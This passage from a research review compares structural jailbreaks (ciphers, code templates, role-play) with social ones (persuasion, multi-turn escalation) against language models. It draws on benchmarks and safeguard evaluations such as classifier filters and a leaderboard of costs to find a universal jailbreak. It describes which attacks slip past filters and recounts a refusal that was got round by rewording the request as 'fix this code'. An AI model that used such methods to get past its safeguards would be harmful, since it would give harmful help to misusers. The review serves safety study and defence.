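When prompts were transferred to three fairly small models, persuasion kept 90% of its success on average (γ = 0.90), CodeAttacker 42% and CipherChat only 14%. Persuasive English probably transfers well because any chat model can read it. The small models may have failed to decode the ciphers. CipherChat also applies the same rule whatever the target, so its low figure may reflect those three models more than how well the attack transfers.

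The consistency scores need even more care. Xu and colleagues attacked 12 questions ten times each and treated a lower β as better. Their values for the attacks in the table match the standard deviation of ten yes-or-no results,

β = √(p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. This is zero if all ten attempts succeed, but also if all ten fail. It is highest, at 0.5, when half succeed. ReNeLLM's high β therefore means that its results were mixed, and CodeAttacker's low one could reflect reliable success on some questions and reliable failure on others. An attack that never worked would get a perfect score.

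### A different set of requests

Xu and colleagues worried that newer models might look safe only because they had been trained on HarmBench. They wrote a second set of requests that overlapped little with HarmBench and repeated the attacks on nine of the ten models. Averaging their published figures over those nine models gives a different ranking of the attacks.

| Attack | HarmBench requests | New requests |
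|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 70.8% | 63.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 65.4% | 75.6% |
| CodeAttacker | 57.4% | 30.9% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 50.3% | 48.7% |
| MultiJail | 31.6% | 17.3% |
| CipherChat | 28.7% | 32.2% |

CodeAttacker led persuasion by 7 points on HarmBench but trailed it by 18 on the new requests. The reason is unclear. Prior exposure to HarmBench should have made the models harder to attack with its requests, but CodeAttacker did much better on those than on the new ones. The new requests may be harder to fit into CodeAttacker's template.

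Some differences between attacks may also be noise. The paper gives two success rates for persuasion on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with HarmBench requests, 15% in one table and 32% in another. For CipherChat on Mistral 7B, the two rates are 68% and 47%. A gap of 10 or 20 points on a single model is therefore weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

In a related experiment, the researchers trained two older models on HarmBench and attacked them again. On Mistral, the success rate of persuasion fell from 80% to 20% and that of CipherChat from 47% to 2%. ReNeLLM's rate fell only from 85% to 70%, and ActorBreaker's from 76% to 58%. On Qwen2.5 7B, persuasion's rate fell from 75% to 42%, but CipherChat's rose from 14% to 38%. Training on known requests apparently protects less against attacks that reword them heavily or spread them over a conversation, though two small models are too few to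 establish a general rule.

Xu and colleagues conclude that "strategy-based" and multi-turn attacks are the most effective. Their strategy-based group includes persuasion but also the structural attacks DAN, CodeAttacker and ReNeLLM, so this conclusion doesn't show that social attacks work better than structural ones.

### Emotional appeals against Base64

In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) drew the much bolder conclusion that psychological manipulation is the main threat to current models. They collected 198 prompts shared on Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025, rewrote each one in 71 ways, and tested the rewritten prompts on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

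| Category | Most successful rewriting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Emotional manipulation | 4.9% |
| Linguistic | Harmless padding | 4.4% |
| Academic | Theoretical discussion | 3.7% |
| Structural | Role-play | 3.5% |
| Social engineering | Claim of expertise | 3.4% |
| Technical | Base64 | 2.7% |
| Encoding | ROT13 (a simple letter cipher) | 1.2% |

The best emotional rewriting succeeded nearly twice as often as Base64. But each figure is for the best method in its category, so the table doesn't show that psychological methods do better on average. Padding a prompt with harmless text, which gives the model no reason to comply, came within half a point of emotional manipulation. A claim of expertise, which is a social appeal, did about as well as role-play.

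The starting prompts also complicate the comparison. People had shared them as ways to exploit models, so many already contained a jailbreak technique. Adding an emotional appeal to a DAN-style prompt mixes role-play with social pressure, while encoding the same prompt in Base64 may hide the persona that made it work. A cleaner test would start from plain harmful requests.

The result also varied by developer. Emotional manipulation reached a success rate of 11.2% on Claude 4 Sonnet, while Base64 did best on GPT-4, at 4.3%. Prompts from Discord, where psychological attacks were most common, succeeded 3.9% of the time on Claude models and 1.6% on OpenAI's. Prompts from GitHub, which were mostly technical, succeeded 0.9% of the time on Claude models and 1.8% on OpenAI's. Gasmi and colleagues describe these differences as small.

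The study's success rates are also hard to reconcile with each other. The overall rate was 2.0%, but the rates were 11.3% and 16.9% in a separate analysis that sorted prompts into two risk groups. The study is decent evidence that emotional framing could succeed more often than a basic encoding on some models of early 2025, but it can't support a claim about which threat is dominant.

### Which attacks get past filters

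An attack that works well on a bare model may fail once the developer adds a filter. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models with 160 questions, then repeated the tests with eight defences, separately and all together. Chouldechova and colleagues criticised this evaluation for giving jailbreaks more attempts than plain requests, but this matters less when comparing the same attack with and without a defence.

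The table gives average success rates across the models. Prompt-Guard is a small classifier from Meta that screens prompts. AIM is a fixed persona. LAA combines a fixed template with an automated search for extra tokens, and DrAttack breaks a request into parts and substitutes harmless-looking words. In PAIR and TAP, another model keeps rewriting the prompt.

| Attack | No defence | Prompt-Guard | All eight defences |
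|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| PAIR | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| DrAttack | 63% | 57% | 36% |
| AIM | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Zulu | 30% | 29% | 4% |
| Base64 | 16% | 16% | 2% |

LAA was the most successful attack on undefended models but failed against Prompt-Guard. Chu and colleagues explain that attacks built from a few well-known templates look alike, so a classifier can easily learn to spot them. PAIR and TAP write a new prompt each time, often in ordinary English, which gives a filter less to recognise.

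DrAttack, a structural attack, survived the combined defences better than any other, so these results don't clearly favour social attacks. Variety seems to matter more than whether a prompt contains a human appeal. Chu and colleagues didn't test attacks designed around persuasion or gradual escalation, so their study can't show how well either would have worked.

Xu and colleagues did test persuasion against defences, on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured the share of an attack's success that a defence removes,

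ν = (α − α_d) / α,

where α is the success rate without the defence and α_d the rate with it. If an attack drops from 60% to 15%, for example, ν is 75%.

| Attack | LlamaGuard, Mistral | LlamaGuard, Llama 3 | Hidden State Guard, Mistral | Hidden State Guard, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttacker | 96% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| CipherChat | 90% | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 33% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
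| ReNeLLM | 59% | 27% | 99% | 100% |
| ActorBreaker | 21% | 52% | 32% | 46% |

LlamaGuard cut CodeAttacker's success rate by over 90%, but persuasion's by only about a third. An attack that is easy to produce from a fixed template is also easy to block. Hidden State Guard, which reads the model's internal states before the model answers, stopped persuasion and the fixed structural attacks completely. It did much worse against the multi-turn attack, perhaps because no single message looked harmful enough. Developers can use such a defence only on models whose internals they control, and Xu and colleagues did not test it against attackers who knew about it and adapted.

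### Why a jailbreak carries over to another model

Whether a jailbreak transfers between models matters to attackers because they can develop it on an open model and then use it on a closed one. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models. The jailbreaks included personas, ciphers, five kinds of persuasion and computer-optimised strings.

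Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. The researchers used the average score to measure a prompt's strength on the first model, and the best of the ten scores to decide whether the prompt worked on the second. If nine answers are refusals that score 0 and the tenth scores 0.9, the strength is 0.09 but the best score is 0.9.

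They also measured whether two models represent ordinary text in similar ways. They gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts and, for each prompt, found the 100 others that each model placed closest to it. Similarity is the overlap between the two sets of links, G and G′:

similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|.

If the models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33.

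The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from roughly 44 shared neighbours in 100 to 59. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked more often on the model it had imitated, even though the imitating model had never seen the other answer a harmful request. This happened in all three pairs they tried.

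They conclude that jailbreaks exploit the way models represent text, which they consider a deeper cause than gaps in safety training. The experiment supports part of this, since changing only harmless behaviour changed which attacks transferred. But two models with similar representations could also have similar gaps in their safety training, so the experiment doesn't rule out mismatched generalization.

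The study's main analysis pools all 33 jailbreaks, so it is less informative about structural versus social attacks than its list of jailbreaks implies. It does suggest a reason why persuasion transferred well for Xu and colleagues and ciphers didn't. Most chat models probably represent ordinary English more similarly than they represent an unusual cipher. None of these studies tested that directly.

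### Why 5% and 49% can both be right

Gasmi and colleagues found that emotional manipulation succeeded 4.9% of the time, while Xu and colleagues found that persuasion succeeded 48.6% of the time. Much of the gap may come from how the studies defined success. Gasmi and colleagues counted only 2.0% of all answers as jailbreaks and labelled another 44.9% neutral, meaning that the model partly complied or gave an ambiguous reply. Counting the neutral answers as successes would have raised their overall rate to about 47%.

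The attacks also differed. PAP uses a new persuasive message for each harmful request, while Gasmi and colleagues applied a general rewriting to prompts they had found online. Most of the models in Xu and colleagues' study were weaker than those in the other study.

Even the same attack on the same model can produce very different figures. DrAttack succeeded on 26.5% of requests to GPT-3.5 in Xu and colleagues' benchmark and 80% in Chu and colleagues'. Differences in the requests probably explain part of the gap. Chu and colleagues included 16 categories of forbidden question, and some hardly needed a jailbreak. Without one, questions about illegal activities succeeded 3% of the time, while those in a category about disclosing the use of AI succeeded 94% of the time.

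Chance also affects the result when an attack gets only one attempt. For nearly a fifth of the prompts that Angell and colleagues tested, the ten answers from one model included both the lowest and the highest possible scores, so a study that collected a single answer could have recorded either.

Comparisons within a study can still be useful, because if the same lenient judge scores every answer, it may raise all the success rates without changing their order. The order can change, however, when the judge is more lenient with some attacks than others, as happened with ABJAttack, or when the requests suit one attack better, as seems to have happened with CodeAttacker.

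### Newer models and old attacks

Most models in these comparisons are at least a year older than the current leading systems. *aiXamine* (2026) has more recent results for PAIR, ciphers and "Jailbroken", a set of direct jailbreaks apparently named after Wei and colleagues' paper. Its scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

| Model | PAIR | Jailbroken | Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 84.2 | 64.9 |
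| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.1 | 83.1 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.0 | 94.9 | 96.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 38.0 | 99.1 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 75.0 | 98.8 | 96.8 |
| Claude 4.5 | 96.0 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.0 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

Known ciphers and fixed jailbreaks had almost stopped working on the newer models tested, while PAIR still worked well on Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. PAIR often writes stories and professional pretexts in plain English, but it can use any framing, so its success isn't purely due to social tactics. Its main advantage may be that it can try again after a refusal.

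Qwen3.5's near-perfect scores are surprising, because Bisconti and colleagues had easily jailbroken earlier Qwen models with fictional stories. Developers can train models against well-known attacks, and Xu and colleagues' experiment with HarmBench showed how much this can lower some success rates. High scores against three familiar kinds of attack don't show that a model will resist a new one.

### Models behind safety classifiers

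A jailbreak of a commercial service often has to get past safety classifiers as well as the model's own training. Anthropic's classifiers are the best documented. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. They used language models to generate many examples of each kind, including disguised and translated ones, and trained classifiers on them. One classifier screens the user's input, and another screens the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

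In an automated test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and compute use rose by 23.7%. Attackers had earlier spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, though the prototype refused too many harmless requests.

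This design also checks the answer, so it could weaken both structural and social attacks, though answers in cipher are still hard to check. Angell and colleagues recommend such external classifiers because developers can update them without retraining the model.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compared protected systems from several developers. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic components and built a program that recombined them. They then sent four models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one.

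| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains; $24 for cyber threats alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |

The cost of finding a universal combination depends on the price of each test and how rare such combinations are. Suppose a test costs $2 and one combination in 30 is universal. An attacker would spend about $60 on average to find one. If only one in 7,000 were universal, the average would be $14,000.

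Some of the components that worked came from public forums and code repositories, where anyone could find them in about 15 minutes. Old structural tricks can therefore still be useful to attackers in combination, even if each does poorly alone. The fuller technical paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also covers earlier versions of the models. It reports that no universal jailbreak was found for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Expert-guided searches found ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains they found at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

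A model can still be vulnerable to jailbreaks when FAR.AI finds no universal one. An attack that worked on 60% of requests would fall below FAR.AI's threshold, and so would each of Xu and colleagues' 13 attacks if judged by its average success rate. FAR.AI also held some attacks back and modelled a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

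Skilled attackers had broken every system that the UK AI Security Institute had tested by December 2025, according to *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). But for some models, the time needed for a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, which suggests that developers had concentrated their protection on the worst harms. More capable models were hardly any safer, as capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies credits the improved resistance to investment in safeguards.

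These results rank systems rather than families of attack, but they show that the choice of system can matter far more than the choice between a cipher and persuasion. Persuasion and CipherChat differ by less than a factor of two in Xu and colleagues' benchmark, while the cost of a universal jailbreak differed by more than a factor of a hundred between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models.

### Does either kind succeed more often?

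Whether persuasion succeeds more often than a structural attack depends on the structural attack. Persuasion usually beats simple ciphers and translation. Whether it beats code formats depends on the requests, and ReNeLLM beat it on both of Xu and colleagues' request sets. In Hong and colleagues' tests of newer hosted models, persuasion was among the weakest attacks, while CodeChameleon was the strongest on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1.

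A structural attack ranking first is also weaker evidence that structural attacks work better than it looks, because the benchmarks contain so many of them. If a benchmark had 12 structural attacks and one persuasive attack, all equally effective, random variation would put a structural attack first 12 times out of 13. Averaging the results within each family avoids this problem, but the social average then depends on a single program that writes persuasive messages. A better program or a skilled person might succeed much more often.

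The classification of multi-turn attacks could affect this comparison most. ActorBreaker came second on HarmBench and first on the new requests, and it held up better against Hidden State Guard than the other attacks in the table. If it counts as social, then social attacks include one of the strongest in the benchmark. But perhaps only some of its conversations rely on the model's earlier compliance, and Xu and colleagues did not separate those from the rest.

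Neither Xu and colleagues nor Chu and colleagues tested a special-token attack. The ChatBug results aren't directly comparable with theirs because they come from different requests and a different judge. Even a shared benchmark would have to separate results by level of access, since pre-filling a model's reply requires more control than sending a persuasive message.

Conley and Chang suggest that developers publish success rates for each family of attack with every new model. Those rates would replace many of these indirect comparisons if developers also agreed on how to measure success.

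## Why research has concentrated on structural attacks

Only one of the 13 attacks in Xu and colleagues' benchmark relies mainly on persuasion. Xu and colleagues may have had few persuasive attacks to choose from, or they may have passed over many. Counting published attacks is a rough way to find out.

### Recounting 34 attacks

The 13 attacks come from a list of 34, dated 2023 to 2025, that Xu and colleagues consider representative. They sort the list into seven types, but one type, "strategy", mixes persuasion with code and role-play. The table instead sorts the same 34 by the working distinction, which counts an attack as social if the text it adds gives a reason that might sway a person.

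| Main device | Attacks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play or fiction | DAN, DeepInception | 2 |
| Another notation | ArtPrompt, CipherChat, CodeAttacker, Flip, MultiJail, QueryAttack | 6 |
| Splitting the request or setting it inside another task | DrAttack, ReNeLLM | 2 |
| Special tokens | None | 0 |
| Persuasion or escalation | PAP, Crescendo | 2 |
| Automated search | AmpleGCG, ArrAttack, AutoDAN, AutoDAN-Turbo, Auto-RT, ColdAttack, DSN, DualBreach, GCG, JailPo, LLM-Adaptive, MAC, PAIR, PAL, TAP | 15 |
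| Doubtful | ActorBreaker, BON, DIE, GPTFuzzer, ICRT, MRJ, Tempest | 7 |

Some attacks are hard to classify. BON ("best of N") tries many randomly altered copies of a prompt, and GPTFuzzer keeps changing a stock of ready-made templates. Both alter the form of a request, but they also depend on automated search. ActorBreaker, MRJ and Tempest work through conversation, which is social only where a step relies on the model's earlier compliance. ICRT may not be social despite the phrase "heuristics and biases" in its title, because triggering a bias is not the same as giving a reason. DIE ("dual intention escape") appears from its name to hide the purpose of a request, which would make it structural.

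Structural attacks outnumber social ones 17 to 2 if all seven are structural, and 12 to 7 if the five that could be social are social. The size of the gap depends heavily on how one classifies conversation. Crescendo counts as social only because escalation does, and without Crescendo, PAP would be the only clear social attack.

The 15 search attacks, the largest group, fit neither the structural nor the social category, because a search can produce gibberish, a story or a plea. Nine of them use signals such as a model's probabilities or internal states, and in the other six another model writes the prompts. LLM-Adaptive combines its search with a fixed template. So researchers have studied structural attacks more than social ones, but they have studied search attacks at least as much as structural ones.

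### What other surveys found

Zhou and colleagues' list of 43 attacks from 36 papers shows a similar pattern. Two entries use persuasion, both versions of Zeng and colleagues' attack, while 29 are labelled as searching through possible prompts. Zhou and colleagues add that researchers still need to turn emotional manipulation and social engineering into concrete attacks.

The survey's selection rules may explain part of the imbalance, because they admitted only papers with a clear attack procedure, fully specified models and numerical results. A person who persuades a model by reacting to each reply has no procedure to write down, so a survey with these rules will find few such attacks even if they are common.

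Hong and colleagues reviewed 272 studies of attacks, defences and datasets, and last updated their collection in May 2026. Their written descriptions of attack categories mention encodings, role-play and gradual escalation, but not persuasion. Giarrusso and colleagues are an exception, since their taxonomy divides persuasion into six kinds.

Researchers who work on social attacks also describe them as neglected. According to *PsychJail* (2026), which tests persuasion over several turns, most jailbreak research still concentrates on optimising single prompts or refining attacks step by step. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* similarly describes the psychology of jailbreaks as neglected. People who propose a new kind of attack have a motive to call it neglected, but the counts support the claim.

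### Attacks that a program can run

The simplest explanation is that structural attacks are convenient. A program can put thousands of requests into a template overnight, and another laboratory can repeat the test with exactly the same prompts. Work on the scale of Hong and colleagues' study needs attacks that run without a person. Their main experiment produced 166,200 answers to harmful requests, and they also released a collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts.

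Xu and colleagues similarly think that searches using a model's probabilities are popular because the feedback is very informative, and that attacks written by other models are popular because they need little manual effort. This is plausible, but it is an interpretation of their list, as they did not ask researchers why they chose their methods.

Convenience is a better explanation for the neglect of human conversation than for the neglect of persuasion, because Zeng and colleagues automated persuasion in 2024 and anyone could have followed them. Token use is not much of an obstacle either. Persuasion uses far more tokens than a code template, but researchers have studied PAIR, which used over five times as many tokens as persuasion in Xu and colleagues' measurements.

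### Fixed lists and single messages

Benchmarks could also push researchers towards structural attacks. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes AdvBench, a standard benchmark, as a list of 520 harmful instructions. Of seven well-known attacks whose test sets Zhou and colleagues list, five were tested on AdvBench, one on another public benchmark, and only one on requests its own researchers had collected.

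A list like this contains the questions to ask, but not who is asking or why. For the book club, it might contain "How does the novel end?" A cipher or a librarian template needs only that question. A social appeal also needs details such as a sick friend or the organiser's permission, which the experimenter has to invent to suit the request. A researcher who starts from the list will therefore probably find a structural attack easier to write, though this is conjecture that fits how the tests work.

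Conversation also multiplies the work. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*, limit the number of queries in an attack on one request to

K₁ + K₂ + … + K_N,

where N is the maximum number of turns and K_t is the number of conversations the attacker has open at turn t. A single message needs one query. Xu and colleagues tested 200 requests on ten models and allowed up to 20 turns, so a single-message attack with one attempt per request needs 2,000 queries and a conversational one may need 40,000. If the attacker keeps three conversations open at once, the limit rises to 120,000.

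Stored conversations require fewer resources, but an attacker's next message normally depends on the last reply, so a script written in advance can't fully reproduce an attack when the reply is unexpected.

Safety training may also focus on single messages. Xu and colleagues suggest that multi-turn attacks work well partly because most safety training data consists of short, single-turn exchanges. If so, models are least trained to refuse attacks spread over a conversation, which researchers have also studied least.

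### Methods from image recognition

Before language models, much research on attacking machine learning dealt with images. Researchers looked for a tiny change to a picture that would make a program misclassify it. In a typical version, the attacker tries to

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel i,

where x is the picture, δ the change, f the classifier, y the correct label, and L a measure of how wrong the classifier is. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, none may change by more than about 3%. The picture still looks the same to a person, so any misclassification is an error. The attacker can calculate which small changes increase L and follow them.

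*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why attacks are harder to optimise on language models than on image classifiers. "Harmful" has no formula, so attackers substituted a goal that does, such as making the model begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. GCG, the 2023 attack best known for gibberish strings, uses this goal. Image attacks are limited to small pixel changes, such as 8/255, but no such limit applies to text because a model should not produce harmful text for any input. Text also consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't adjust it smoothly, and the search is close to random guessing.

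Automated attacks beat humans in image recognition, but Rando and colleagues argue that the best attacks on language models often come from human experts, and that many rely on methods that are hard to optimise, such as personas, long conversations and social engineering. The automated tools inherited from image recognition are therefore badly suited to finding social attacks.

This history helps explain the nine attacks in Xu and colleagues' list that use probabilities or internal signals. Zhou and colleagues point to forerunners such as AutoPrompt, which optimised prompts in 2020, and warn that later jailbreak papers often build on influential earlier ones. But the history explains little about role-play and ciphers. Users were sharing DAN prompts in early 2023, and the idea of asking in Morse code did not require image research.

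### Bounties and contests

A universal jailbreak must work on most harmful requests without changes, which is close to the definition of a structural attack. A prize for finding one would tend to reward templates over conversations that someone has to adapt each time. Attackers who tested the prototype of Anthropic's classifiers were looking for a universal jailbreak, and most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues later catalogued, which came mainly from experts, used ciphers. This is consistent with the incentive having shaped the attacks but doesn't prove it, because experts may have used ciphers simply because they worked. A proper test would compare what people submit under different prize rules.

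Other contests reward different attacks. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports on the Arena, a website where people compete for money by getting AI models to break their rules. In October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants hide instructions in material that an AI agent finds during a task, such as a web page or forum post. This is prompt injection rather than jailbreaking in the narrow sense, so the prizes do little to encourage new role-play templates or ciphers for chatbots.

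### When giving in may be the right answer

Suppose the book club's assistant won't reveal the ending in English but reveals it in Base64. It has made a mistake in one of the two cases, whatever the club's rule is. Write R(P) for the right response to a request P. A change of notation T tells the assistant nothing new about the person or the purpose, so

R(T(P)) = R(P).

Adding a reason c is different, because the correct response to the prompt with the reason, R(P + c), may differ from the correct response without it, R(P). If the organiser really has given a member permission, the assistant should answer her and still refuse everyone else. A changed answer therefore doesn't by itself show a fault in the model, and the model usually can't check whether the reason is true.

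A clear fault is probably easier to publish and to fix, though this is a guess about how reviewers and developers think. The argument applies better to ciphers and special tokens than to role-play, because a request for a villain's speech may deserve a different answer when it is for a novel.

A dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows how hard it can be to agree on what counts as a jailbreak. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the security expert Kate Moussouris on the finding that led to an export ban on the model. Researchers gave the model code with known or deliberately planted security flaws and asked it to review the code for security issues. When it refused, they asked it to "fix this code", then turned the results by hand, over several steps, into scripts for testing the repairs. Willison thinks it absurd to call this a jailbreak, because fixing security flaws is one of the most useful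 things a coding model does, but the government evidently disagreed. The request contained no cipher, role-played character or forged message, so the dispute was entirely about whether the model should have helped.

### The trouble with human attackers

To study people who jailbreak models through persuasion, researchers have to find them, pay them or keep them interested, and protect them from harmful content they may read. Even Xu and colleagues, who used people only to settle disagreements between judges, warned their student reviewers about offensive content and promised them anonymity. A study of human attackers has to take these precautions for everyone who writes a prompt, and normally has to pass an ethics review too.

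Skilled attackers are also scarce. Kahn reports that the original Arena's best performer was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking models, and that the Arena's community grew to about 15,000 people. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said the community would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep people engaged. The company vets participants in its private contests and has them sign nondisclosure agreements, so their best conversations may never reach the research literature.

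These burdens are real, but no one knows how much research they have prevented. Inie and colleagues found attackers to interview and Giarrusso and colleagues recruited students, so an ordinary university group can do this work.

### "Do not write that jailbreak paper"

Rando, a researcher in the field and its best-known critic, argues in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* that too many papers take a well-known weakness and report a success rate a few points higher. The blog post, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, compares jailbreak research to the competition for slightly better accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures.

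Rando asks researchers to stop looking for new versions of two structural attacks, role-play and encodings, because they already know that both can jailbreak models. He also sees little value in showing that a small change makes a blocked attack work again, because everyone knows that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place. He would rather see attacks on defences that their makers claim are robust, or on new kinds of system. As evidence that small improvements matter little, he notes that researchers still test robustness with the original GCG rather than its slightly better successors.

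The lists give him some support. Zhou and colleagues list GCG, AmpleGCG and Faster-GCG separately. Xu and colleagues rate 12 of their 34 attacks as low in diversity, meaning each produces fewer than ten versions of a prompt for any one request. They also complain that attacks designed by people often reuse fixed patterns.

His argument doesn't favour social attacks, however. He cares whether a paper reveals a weakness nobody knew about, and by that standard a forty-first persuasion technique is as minor a variation as a new cipher.

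Rando reports that some colleagues replied that researchers judge the importance of their own work poorly, so reviewers should help judge it. Others said that incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to something better. He largely agrees, but thinks those people could learn as much from more promising problems. Another reply was that models are getting safer. Rando answers that much of the progress comes from closed systems with many components, which protect users but make it harder for outsiders to learn why an attack fails.

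Automated attacks can also help defenders. The Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* describes a small open model that writes jailbreaks, 53% of which worked on GPT-5, compared with 13% for the next best automated method. The model could also produce examples for training classifiers to detect attacks. A person attacking a model through conversation would produce much less data for the same effort.

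### Why defenders worry about reusable attacks

The strongest case for studying templates is how they spread. Suppose finding one takes ten hours and each use takes a minute, while talking the model round takes half an hour for every request. For n requests, the template saves time when

600 + n < 30n,

which is true from the 21st request on. Someone with one question should just have the conversation. But once a person posts the template online, nobody else has to spend the ten hours, and people with no skill at all can use it.

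Defenders can copy a reusable template too, which makes it easier to block. Fixed prompts such as AIM stopped working when Chu and colleagues added a small classifier, and OpenAI had largely blocked the prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection by November 2023. The most dangerous attack would be one that anyone can reuse but that looks different each time, and a program that writes a new persuasive message for every request comes close. Reusability is therefore a reason to study reusable attacks, but not a reason to leave persuasion out.

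### What ordinary users try

A benchmark built from templates may also be a poor guide to ordinary misuse. Choi and colleagues argue that developers should test a model on what its own users do, and that conversations with a companion chatbot look nothing like requests to an assistant. The table sorts the conversations they collected from users of Luda, a chatbot that played a female college student.

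| What the user was doing | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Chatting, with no test in mind | 300 |
| Testing the technology | 109 |
| Raising social issues to see the reaction | 70 |
| "Taming" the chatbot or treating it as a dating game | 59 |
| Hate speech or sexual harassment | 51 |
| Trying to extract personal information | 20 |

"Taming" means shaping the chatbot's behaviour to suit the user, often towards sexual talk. It works through a relationship built up over time, which a list of 520 instructions can't represent. The data show that some users push a chatbot socially. They can't show how common this is on a modern assistant, because people chose which conversations to post and Luda became popular in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

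Other evidence suggests that amateurs use structural attacks too. The prompts that Shen and colleagues collected from online communities were largely role-play, and the students in Rome used role-play far more than persuasion, and persuasion more than encodings. Online collections probably exaggerate the share of templates, because templates are easier to paste and share than clever conversations. Researchers and ordinary users have both been interested in role-play, but researchers seem to have been more interested in ciphers.

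### Where attention is moving

Researchers are studying conversational attacks more. The four attacks in Xu and colleagues' list that rely mainly on a long conversation (Crescendo, MRJ, ActorBreaker and Tempest) all date from 2024 or 2025. *MultiBreak* (2026) offers 10,389 multi-turn prompts covering 2,665 harmful aims, compared with 537 conversations in the 2024 collection of human jailbreaks. It criticises earlier multi-turn benchmarks for being small or relying on templates.

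More research on multi-turn attacks doesn't necessarily mean more research on social pressure. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues describe four ways to organise a multi-turn attack: escalating within a conversation, revising the strategy after each reply, exploring several conversations at once, and splitting the goal across separate sessions. Only escalation clearly resembles pressure on a person. In controlled tests of the first two, they found that success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised the conversation than on its length or the number of queries. They conclude that defences that examine one turn at a time can't be enough.

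Researchers are also testing persuasion in new settings. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tried persuasive jailbreaks on open models in several Indian languages. The models were more vulnerable in English and Hindi, which they handle fluently, and the lower success rates in some other languages often reflected poor command of the language. Persuasion seems to work only when the model understands the appeal, much as a cipher works only when the model can decode it. The study found something that tests in English could not have shown, though Rando might call it incremental because it applies a known method to new languages.

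The move to agents, however, could favour specialists in web pages and file formats over talkers like the lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson told Kahn that when the first Arena contest opened in September 2024, most AI products were chatbots, and clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected ones within about a day. Setting up an attack on an agent now takes much more technical skill, and fewer people are able and willing to do it. Still, attackers also use social engineering against agents. In the email contest that Damianakis and Psounis studied, two-thirds of the sampled attack templates included it.
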